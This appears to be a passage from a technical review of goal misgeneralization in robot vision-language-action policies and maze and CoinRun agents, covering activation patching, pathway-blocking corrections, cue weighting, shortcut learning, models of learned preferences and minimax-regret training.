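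Activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another, can show whether the network uses a piece of information, as it did for the maze-solving mouse. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (Swann, Papillon and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to VLAs.

Suppose the robot sees an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and is instructed to get the apple. The copied activity might encode the requested object, the layout of the scene or the target's location. Three source runs can distinguish these possibilities. The table shows where the arm should go after the copying.

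| Source run | Copied activity identifies the object | Copied activity describes the layout | Copied activity gives the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, banana requested | right | left | right |
| Objects swapped, apple requested | left | right | right |
| Objects swapped, banana requested | right | right | left |

The researchers measured how far the copying moved the arm's path τ towards the path it takes when the instruction asks for the other object:

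*E* = ⟨τ(patched) − τ(original), τ(other) − τ(original)⟩ / ‖τ(other) − τ(original)‖².

*E* is 0 if the copying has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the path all the way. Unlike *D*, *E* depends on the direction of the shift. In the milk example, again considering only the endpoint, a shift of 3 cm to the left gives 0.3 and one of 3 cm upwards gives 0.

The three VLAs in the study, including π0.5, gave similar results. Early activity at the object's name determined which object the arm went for, and early activity at the image positions carried the layout. Later activity at the text positions carried the target's location, as did later activity at the image positions in π0.5. The part of the network that computes movements received this location through a band of only one to three layers. When Swann and colleagues copied activity into that band from a run with a different object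 in the same location, the magnitude of *E* never exceeded 0.022.

In these scenes, the instruction selected the action through the object's position in the image. The evidence covers 13 pairs of objects, two locations and only the first moment of each trial. The scenes did not set the instruction against a habitual task, so they show how an instruction works when the agent follows it, but they don't explain why an instruction fails to override a habit.

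### Instructions that trigger the wrong familiar task

An instruction can strongly affect what an agent does without the agent following it. Chen and colleagues altered instructions or scenes in 381 trials with π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. It repeated the original task in 52% of trials, carried out another task from its training in 15%, and did roughly what the change required in 27%.

The switches to a different task are the most informative, especially in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once in that suite, π0.5 carried out some other familiar task in 21 of 30 trials. Because the scene is the same for every task, the new wording must have determined which task π0.5 switched to, even though it didn't describe that task.

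Vision still guided these movements. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another, then moved that other object 10 cm from the requested object's usual spot. π0.5 went for the wrong object at its shifted position every time, which a robot repeating memorized coordinates could not have done.

The network's activity also indicated which familiar task the robot would carry out. For 45 Goal trials in which π0.5 had switched tasks, the researchers compared the network's activity under the altered instruction with that under each of the ten training instructions. In 34 of the trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

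When Chen and colleagues replaced π0.5's activity throughout a trial with activity from another task, the arm ended up nearer that task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls, but it never completed the other task. The substituted activity came from the start of that task, so the network no longer had current visual information to guide a grasp.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

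The instruction shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found, in which a request sends the arm to where the object stood in training, is a case of the same problem. This behavior is puzzling in π0.5 because the model seems to locate the object. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name that went to the new position rose from 0 to 30%, but the arm still usually goes to a moved object's old position.

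An instruction can influence π0.5's movements through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, information from the words passes to the image positions and then to the positions that compute the movement. In the direct pathway, it passes from the words straight to the movement positions. The researchers blocked one pathway at a time by setting the relevant attention to zero, without changing the image or the instruction.

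If π0.5 located the moved object but did not use that information, blocking the grounding pathway would not reduce its reaches to the object. If the direct pathway was steering the arm to the object's old location, blocking that pathway would increase reaches to the object. The table shows the results of 200 trials per condition, in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

| Blocked pathway | Gripper first closed on the moved object | Gripper first closed at its old place | Task completed |
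|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column again excludes two of the five tasks (80 trials) because reaches in them might reflect habit. In the other 120 trials, blocking the direct pathway raised the rate of reaches from 24% to 53%.

π0.5's instruction was therefore not unread, and the scene alone did not overrule it. The instruction drew the arm towards the object's present position by one route and towards its old position by the other, and the old position usually won. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same place, which hides the conflict. There π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct pathway blocked.

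In another test with the orange juice moved, the movement positions received an instruction for a different object while the image positions still received the request for orange juice. The arm went to the other object's training location in 16 of 50 trials, but never did so when the movement positions received the real request or no instruction. This supports the idea that the direct pathway carries a remembered location.

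π0 behaves much like π0.5 but apparently for a different reason. Its attention does not follow a moved object, and blocking either pathway produced no reaches to the object in 200 trials. It seems to have lost the link between the name and the object, whereas π0.5 still has the link but usually follows the remembered place.

The two routes partly overlap. In π0.5, the word positions also take in information from the image, so blocking the direct pathway may remove some useful information along with the habit. All these tests took place in simulation.

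### Suppressing the remembered place

Zhang and colleagues used these blocks to build a correction for π0.5 called Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 refines its random starting numbers in ten steps, and at each step the network computes a velocity *v*, which specifies how the numbers should change. The method computes *v* again with each pathway blocked and takes the differences as the pathways' contributions:

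*v*(grounding) = *v* − *v*(grounding blocked)

*v*(direct) = *v* − *v*(direct blocked).

For the grounding contribution, it blocks only the main camera's access to the names of objects. It then replaces *v* with

*v* + *a* · *v*(grounding) − *b* · *v*(direct).

The researchers set *a* to 5 and *b* to 1, which strengthens the grounding contribution and subtracts the direct contribution in full. The method needs no further training and no information about where the objects are.

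In the Object suite with exchanged objects, π0.5 reached the requested object in 52.6% of trials with the method, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Each half of the correction also helped on its own. In 200 trials from starting positions not used to choose *a* and *b*, the unmodified policy reached the requested object 42 times. Removing the direct contribution raised this to 75, strengthening the grounding contribution raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105.

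The correction depends on an existing link between name and object. Reaches to the moved milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but reaches to the BBQ sauce stayed at 0. With π0, the method produced six reaches in 500 trials and no completed tasks.

Strengthening the whole instruction can make an agent less likely to follow it, because doing so also strengthens the instruction's association with the object's location in training. A method by Fang and colleagues that does this cut π0.5's reaches to the moved soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the grasps landed instead on the butter, which stood where the soup had been in training.

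### Scoring the response and the goal separately

An agent can respond to its goal input without pursuing the goal that the input names. For example, a robot arm told to get the milk might go to where the milk was during training, even though the milk has been moved. The arm will seem to follow instructions if the experimenter only checks whether its behaviour changes with the instruction, but it will seem to ignore them if the experimenter only checks task success. A better test records whether the arm goes to the requested object, the place where that object was during training, the scene's usual target or somewhere else.

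The place where the requested object stood in training must also differ from the place where the scene's usual object stands. When Jiang and colleagues changed the request, π0.5 mostly approached the scene's usual object, which suggests that the scene determined the movement. But Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 went to the requested object's training place in 157 of 200 trials and to the scene's usual place in only 36. Each task in this suite puts its target in one of two places, so the usual object can stand where the requested one stood in training, and either the scene or the request could explain a reach to that spot.

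Zhang and colleagues used only scenes in which the two places differed, which may explain part of the disagreement but can't explain all of it. In those scenes a third object occupied the requested object's training place, and Jiang and colleagues' results imply that π0.5 approached a third object in almost no trials.

Task success rates also left out many trials in which the model chose the correct object. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 Goal and Spatial tasks with moved objects. In five of them, π0.5 reached the requested object in 60 to 100% of trials but never completed the task.

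## What decides which signal wins

Tests of a network's internals can show which route a signal takes to the robot's arm, but not why training made one route stronger than another. Possible explanations are how much the goal input adds to what the scene already reveals, how reliable each signal was during training, how easily the network can extract each signal, and what the agent had learned before.

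### What the instruction adds to the scene

The ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite are equally common and share one scene, so a policy that sees only the image lacks log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the task. In the Object suite, the layout reveals the task, so the image is enough to identify it. *LangForce* trained a policy that never received an instruction. That policy succeeded in 99.6% of Object trials but only 9.8% of Goal trials, where the same kind of model with instructions reached 97.4%.

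Xie and Alanwar tested whether obedience follows this difference. In 21,350 simulated trials with OpenVLA-OFT, they varied which task the instruction requested and how readable the sentence was. In the conflict trials, they started the policy in one task's scene and gave it the instruction for another task that was possible there. They used six versions of each instruction, from the original sentence to an empty one, and recorded which task the policy completed first. They then repeated the test with π0.5. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each policy completed the instructed task in the Goal suite.

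| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters, or nothing | 10–13 | 7–12 |

Both policies followed the instruction almost perfectly as long as the sentence was intact, except for OpenVLA-OFT in the Object suite. There, at every level of alteration, including the original sentence, it carried out the scene's own task in 97 to 100% of conflict trials and the instructed task in at most 1%.

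These results came from separately fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which might have differed in other ways. But a single version trained on all the suites followed the instruction in 98% of conflict trials in the Goal scene and 0% in the Object scenes, so the same network used instructions only where training had made them necessary.

In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check by translating LIBERO's instructions into nine languages while keeping the scenes and tasks the same. The next table compares their results with those for unreadable instructions and for the policy trained without instructions. Each figure is the percentage of trials in which the policy completed the requested task.

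| Policy | Instruction | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in *LangForce* | never given, even in training | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Xie and Alanwar) | random letters, or nothing | 10–13 | 61–64 | 97–100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Dong and colleagues) | translated | 6–15 | 49–64 | 73–98 |
| π0.5 (Xie and Alanwar) | random letters, or nothing | 7–12 | 76–79 | 62–72 |
| π0.5 (Dong and colleagues) | translated | 11–17 | 68–75 | 68–81 |

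In every row, performance collapses in the Goal suite and is much better in the other two. The correlation is strong, but the three suites also differ in their objects and movements.

The amount of information that the instruction adds may also change within a trial. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures with translated instructions and recorded the first step that went irrecoverably wrong in each. That step was the movement towards the target in 53 failures and the grasp in 18. This makes sense, because once the arm has reached the target, the image is usually enough to determine what to do next.

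#### When the instruction adds nothing

Redundancy does not determine what happens in a conflict. In Xie and Alanwar's conflict trials in the Object suite, π0.5 still followed the instruction 28% of the time, completed the task associated with the scene 30% of the time, and completed neither task 42% of the time.

The influence that remained hurt performance. OpenVLA-OFT did the wrong task competently, while π0.5 often failed to complete either task. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest a possible reason. π0.5 tends to reach for the place where the requested object was during training, and a different object may now be there.

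π0.5's 28% obedience rate in conflicts is also well above the 11.5% that Jiang and colleagues found for it in almost the same test. Xie and Alanwar used a publicly available fine-tuned version from the LeRobot project, and differences between fine-tuned versions may explain the gap. If so, the 28% reflects one training run more than π0.5 in general.

### How reliable each signal is

Perception researchers have a standard for how much weight a cue deserves. The ideal observer is a hypothetical judge that combines cues so as to make the smallest possible error on average. Suppose an image and a sentence both indicate the position of a marker, with independent errors of variance σ²(image) and σ²(text). The ideal observer takes a weighted average of the two positions and gives the image the weight

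*w*(image) = σ²(text) / (σ²(image) + σ²(text)).

For example, the image places the marker at 50 cm with a typical error of 2 cm, and the sentence places it at 60 cm with a typical error of 4 cm. The image then gets a weight of 16/(4 + 16) = 0.8, and the estimate is 52 cm. If blur raises the image's typical error to 8 cm, its weight falls to 16/(64 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate moves to 58 cm. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that people combine their senses in much this way. When experimenters add visual noise, for instance, people rely more on touch.

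The ideal observer still uses the weaker cue because it makes the combined estimate more accurate. In the first case, the combined estimate has a typical error of about 1.8 cm, smaller than with either cue alone. A cue's weight depends on its errors, and it does not lose that weight merely because another cue usually agrees with it.

The same reasoning applies to a robot, although it must choose one object rather than average two. Suppose the instruction and the layout each indicate the wrong object in one trial out of a hundred, independently. When they disagree about two equally likely objects, each signal has an even chance of being right, so an ideal observer would have no reason to favour the layout. OpenVLA-OFT favoured it in practically every conflict trial in the Object suite. π0.5 came closer to an even split, with 28% against 30%, but it failed at both tasks in the other 42% of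 trials, where an ideal observer would have completed one.

This departure from the ideal makes some sense given LIBERO's training data. The rule assumes that the cues err independently, but in this data neither cue is ever wrong, so a policy that ignores one cue can do as well in training as a policy that uses both. Ignoring a cue hurts performance only when the two conflict, which never happens in training.

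When both cues contribute, some models give more weight to the more reliable one. Xie and Alanwar gave the marker task to six vision-language models, which answer questions about images but do not control robots. They varied the blur of the image and the precision of the sentence, and made the image and sentence disagree slightly. All six models gave the image more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted too little. For each 0.10 increase in the ideal weight, the models' weight rose by 0.011 to 0.082.

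Even this adjustment may not involve weighing the two cues against each other on each trial. Depending on the model, between 39 and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. A model that repeats that midpoint on 70% of trials and answers from the image on the other 30% gives the image an average weight of 0.3 without combining the two cues on any trial.

The same test is difficult to run on a robot, because the robot needs the image to carry out the task as well as to identify it. When Xie and Alanwar blurred the cameras in the Goal suite, completion of the instructed task fell from 97% to 11%. An ideal observer would rely more on the instruction as the image got worse, but a robot that can't see the bowl can't pick it up, even if it is trying to follow the instruction.

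### How easily the network can extract a feature

A reliable feature can still lose to one that is easier to find in the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it), two properties that earlier work had often confused.

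The researchers built artificial datasets in which they could set a feature's reliability and its strength. Each example was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two hidden features, and the network had to sort the examples into two classes. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was right at most 90% of the time, but the researchers could amplify it so that it took up more of the input. In one set of tests, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong as the core feature.

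The two features were correlated, so some reliance on the shortcut was justified. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed how much the best possible classifier would rely on it and counted only the excess as bias. Networks favoured the amplified shortcut when the features were equally reliable, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was less reliable. The bias grew with the number of layers, and purely linear networks showed little of it.

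One version used pictures, which are closer to what an agent sees. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the class with a certain reliability. ResNet-18, an image network, favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Size alone might therefore make a network more likely to rely on a background than on a small object in front of it.

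In real data, a cue's reliability is hard to separate from its availability, or how easily it is learned. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the true label rises. A reliable correlate may therefore have an advantage both because it is right more often and because it is easier to learn.

These experiments used classifiers, but several results with agents fit their findings. Hill and colleagues suggested that their agent extended the word "dax" to new objects by colour because pixel values provide colour directly. Chance may decide when neither reliability nor ease favours one feature. This seemed to happen with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, which could find a yellow line equally well through the red or the green channel.

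### A coloured square that the robot ignored

Xie and Alanwar tried to induce the Object suite's result in the Goal suite, where the instruction had been essential, by making the instruction redundant. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the suite's 428 demonstrations, with a square painted in the corner of every frame from the main camera. The square had a different colour for each of the ten tasks, so the task could be identified perfectly from the image alone. They fine-tuned a second model in the same way without the square.

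Redundancy alone did not lead the model trained with squares to ignore its instruction. When the square showed one task and an intact instruction requested another, this model followed the instruction in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable and only the square indicated the task, the model trained with squares completed that task in 7 to 8% of trials, and the other model did so in 3 to 6%. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of at most five percentage points.

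Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model having already learned to use instructions. The instruction therefore soon explained the demonstrations, leaving almost no error for the square to reduce. They say the layout had the advantage in the Object suite because the network's image processing already represented it. They compare this with the Stroop effect, in which printing the word "red" in green slows a fluent reader who is naming the ink colour, but not a child who cannot read.

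The experiment supports the head-start explanation but doesn't prove it. The square covered only 1/64 of the main camera's picture, so it may have been too small to compete with the instruction, which would fit Hermann and colleagues' results on size. The fine-tuning was also low-rank, which restricts how far the network's weights can change. Training a third model with the square and no instruction would show whether the network could learn from the square at all.

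The robot also uses the square and the layout differently. It has to process the positions of the groceries to grasp one, so information about the layout affects its movements anyway, whereas it never needs the square to control its arm. This difference could explain the result even without a head start.

The signal learned first may not always win, either. *APT* describes a training method in which the part of the policy that produces movements first learns from images alone, and the instruction is added only afterwards. If the first signal always won, this order should make the policy worse at following instructions, but the method is meant to make it better.

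### Goals learned one after another

Brown and Young studied order more systematically, using maze agents trained from scratch. These agents had no goal input, so the competing signals were the colour and shape of the goal object. The researchers combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) to make 12 goals, and trained one agent on each. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted three million steps.

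The test objects also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The 24 possible objects form 276 pairs, and every agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

#### One score for each object

Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among these objects. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. The predicted probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

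*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

The logistic model makes the strong assumption that each option has a single score and that choices depend only on the difference between scores. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, their scores differ by 1. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, the scores of A and C differ by 2, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

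The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. That figure is an average over about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The preferences were therefore mostly consistent, even though training had never compared these objects.

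#### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not for every goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.

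Agents also tended to keep valuing features of an earlier goal after training on a new one. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. The same was true on average across all the two-stage agents.

An earlier goal could also prevent a new preference from forming. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, it came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because an agent that already seeks red things can find a red cross without learning anything about its shape.

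Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In both cases, the second cue is perfectly reliable, but the first already predicts the outcome. The order of training mattered in the mazes mainly when the two goals shared a feature in this way.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

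Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
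2. Start with ten equal hidden numbers *w*, and compute the value of an object as *v* = φ · *Sw*. The table of numbers *S* determines how strongly each feature influences learning and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability that the agent reaches A first is e^*v*(A) / (e^*v*(A) + e^*v*(B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
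4. Simulate a training stage by changing *w* in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the objective below.
5. If there is a second stage, continue from the resulting *w* with the new goal.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, let *p* be the predicted probability that the agent reaches it. The objective is

*J* = *p* + τ · *h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

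The first term of *J* rewards reaching the goal. The second is largest when the outcome is completely uncertain, so it stops the goal's value from growing without limit. *J* is highest when that value is 1/τ.

The researchers also fitted *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to bring the predicted choices as close as possible to the observed ones. Together these contain 57 adjustable numbers. The same 57 numbers apply to every agent, so predictions differ between agents only because of their training histories.

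#### A worked example

A simplified case shows how the method produces the effects of earlier goals. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, all values start at zero, and each stage continues until the goal's value reaches 2. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. When training switches to a red cross, the new goal is already worth 1 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 1 equally, so red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5.

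| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row shows all three effects. Diamond keeps its value, red gains, and cross ends at half the value it would have had without the first stage. Reversing the order swaps the values of cross and diamond. If the goals had been a blue diamond and a red cross, each of the four features would have ended at 1 in either order, which fits the weak effect of order when goals share no feature.

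The fitted version also lets features differ in strength. Brown and Young obtained a strength of 8.9 for cross, about 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Shape therefore only tends to beat colour, since red and blue are both stronger than diamond. If the values start at zero, these strengths mean that training on a red cross would put about two thirds of the goal's value on its shape, while training on a red diamond would put more than half on its colour. This agrees with what the two agents did.

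#### How well it predicts

Brown and Young fitted the model to 298 agents, including those trained with an unrewarded object, and compared it with simpler versions. The loss in the table measures the gap between predicted and observed probabilities, so lower is better and zero would be perfect. For the middle column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

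| Version | Loss, all agents | Loss, fitted on one stage and tested on two | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No influence between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The method predicts well, even for kinds of training it was not fitted on. When it was fitted on three quarters of the training histories and tested on the rest, the loss rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have achieved a loss below 0.125.

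Accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0% if only the trials in which the agent reached one of the two objects are counted. One likely reason is that this measure gives full weight to pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, so its preference is estimated from few trials.

Ignoring the order of the stages makes predictions only slightly worse, while using only the last stage makes them much worse. Earlier training therefore clearly matters, but for most predictions it is enough to know which goals an agent has trained on, without their order. Order explains a small part of the differences between agents. It matters more in the middle column, where ignoring it raises the loss from 0.185 to 0.202.

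#### Limits of the method

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found large differences among agents that varied only in their random seed, an unusual preference in any one of Brown and Young's agents may be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more trustworthy.

All the agents used one learning algorithm, one kind of network and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so it cannot represent an agent that values red crosses but not other red things or other crosses. However, a version that allowed such combinations did not predict better.

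Applying the method to instructions would be a further step. A red cross has the same colour and shape in every maze, but the word "milk" matters only when the scene contains milk. A robot that obeys in one scene and not in another has no single value for "follow the instruction", so a model of its behaviour would also need to include the scene.

### Choices with no obvious cause

Scores like those of Brown and Young predict which object an agent reaches more often over 100 mazes, but not which one it will reach in a particular maze. If an agent reaches the cross in 70 mazes and the ring in 30, the scores don't explain why the outcome differed between mazes.

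Which signal wins may not be random. Dorn and colleagues (2023) proposed that subtle features of the environment act as a goal input, which they called implicit goal conditioning, to explain their agents' seemingly inexplicable choices. They tried to find which features favour which goal.

The idea fits the results of Mini and colleagues' cheese maze experiment, where distances between landmarks helped predict the mouse's choice even though nobody had intended them as a signal.

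The claim that a feature of the maze decides whether the agent chooses the cross or the ring is hard to refute unless the researcher names the feature in advance. Any two mazes differ in many ways, so a search will always find something that separates the mazes where the agent chose the cross from those where it chose the ring. A feature identified in one set of mazes should predict the agent's choices in another set. Changing only that feature of a maze should also change how often the agent chooses each object, over enough runs to allow for the randomness in its actions.

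## How training and run-time changes alter the winner

An agent can learn to follow a correlate instead of the goal because nothing in training penalizes it for doing so. One remedy is to add levels in which following the correlate loses reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls these distinguishing levels, in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still miss the best possible reward. For example, in a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, an agent can run to the end without touching the coin.

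### What rare exceptions cost an agent

Suppose that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing and that the best possible reward in every level is 1. If following the correlate costs *C* in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, an agent that always follows it earns an average of

1 − α*C*.

With α = 2% and *C* = 1, the agent earns 0.98. The loss is even smaller in CoinRun, because an agent that runs to the end hits many coins on the way. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained collected 59.13% of the moved coins, so *C* is at most about 0.41. With 2% of coins moved, such an agent would lose at most 0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008. It would gain more by cutting its death rate from 5% to 4% of levels than by learning to look for the coin.

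*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this arithmetic as a theorem. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so let ε be how far average reward is below the best possible when training stops. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. That policy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If 90% of levels are distinguishing once the agent is in use, the same policy loses 0.9*C*. The theorem shows that training can end this way but not how often it does.

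The average loss also understates the pressure on the agent to look for the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels in which looking for the coin earns more reward than running past it. Training on each of these levels can change the network a little, and the changes may add up even while the average reward barely moves.

### Moving the coin and the cheese during training

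Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels, and tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin to the end of the level, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers tried no share between zero and 2%, so an even smaller one might have been enough.

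Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end instead of how often it moved. They placed the coin at random among horizontal positions spaced at 10% of the level's length. When it could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level, it had three possible positions, so it was short of the end in about two thirds of the levels. Agents trained this way also collected coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 levels. Agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests they had been hitting it by chance. The agents in these experiments had a memory and used a different learning algorithm from those of Langosco and colleagues, so the result does not depend on one kind of agent.

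Changing agents' behavior took more variation in the cheese maze than in CoinRun. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location until the region was quite large. This is puzzling if α alone determines which cue agents follow. In a region of five by five tiles, the cheese is off the corner square in about 24 of 25 levels, a far larger share than the 2% that had a large effect in CoinRun.

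The share depends on which proxy goal is meant. "Go to the corner square" fails in 96% of those levels, but "go to the top right and look for cheese there" succeeds in all of them, so enlarging the region penalizes only the first rule. CoinRun agents could have learned a similar rule, running to the last fifth of the level before looking for the coin, but Shah and colleagues' agents evidently did not. Perhaps this is because an agent running right sees coins on its way, whereas cheese outside the region often lies on another branch of the maze.

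To randomize the position of the coin or the cheese, a designer must at least suspect that position is the correlate. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty with diverse training data, because nobody can anticipate every feature that might matter. But longer training episodes can remove some correlates without anyone having identified them. In another of their games, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters, which were almost always present during the first 25 steps. In longer tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

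### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A fixed mixture of levels keeps the share of exceptions constant however badly the agent does in them. Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary, a second procedure that looks for levels in which the agent does worse than it could. The measure is regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level θ and the reward that the policy π earns there:

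*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, ignoring the small penalty for slow routes, regret works out as follows.

| Level | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that looked for low reward would choose the third level as readily as the second, although no agent can learn anything from the third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports a test of such an adversary. In most versions of the test, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels, and the agents did not learn to solve even ordinary levels.

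#### What the theorem guarantees

The ideal version of the method finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all mixtures of levels an adversary could choose. By the theorem, if training finds a policy within ε of this minimum, that policy's average reward on any mixture of levels in the same space will be within ε of the best possible, however rare those levels were in ordinary training.

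The adversary could have chosen the mixture of levels that the agent meets after training, so the agent's regret on that mixture cannot exceed its worst regret. The smallest possible worst regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can play each one perfectly. The agent's regret after training is therefore at most ε.

Both steps rest on assumptions. The levels the agent meets after training must be among those the adversary can reach, and the reward must be correct in them. The agent must also see everything relevant about a level. If two levels look alike but require different actions, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee weakens. The theorem also assumes a perfect adversary, though the bound worsens only in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of perfect.

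An adversary can expose a proxy goal that nobody has identified, but only if someone supplies a generator that can produce levels in which the proxy fails. CoinRun's original generator always put the coin at the far right, so an adversary limited to its levels could not have exposed the proxy.

#### How the adversary finds levels

The simpler of the two adversaries, robust prioritized level replay, works in a cycle.

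1. It draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the regret in each.
2. It keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates.
3. The agent trains on levels from this store, and the adversary updates their estimates.

The second adversary, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that produce high regret too. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. They could therefore produce variants of a distinguishing level that ACCEL had already found, but not create the first one.

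Both depend on the best possible reward. The practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. For comparison, the researchers computed the exact maximum by solving each level with a separate program, which is possible only in simple games.

#### Where each method still fails

The experiments used three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. The standard method, training on a fixed mixture, needed about 10% in the cheese maze and in keys and chests. It needed about 1% in the third game, where the cheese is on a dish in ordinary levels and away from it in distinguishing ones.

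With either adversary and either estimate of regret, agents in the cheese maze learned to seek the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some combinations succeeded at smaller shares. The weakest combination was level replay with estimated regret. The strongest, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of the 1.6 million new levels drawn in each cheese game would be distinguishing, according to a rough calculation from the training settings.

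When the share was exactly zero, the adversaries failed because they had nothing to find. But ACCEL succeeded even at zero when the researchers let its edits move the cheese to any square. This reintroduces some of the designer's knowledge, since someone has to decide which features the edits may change.

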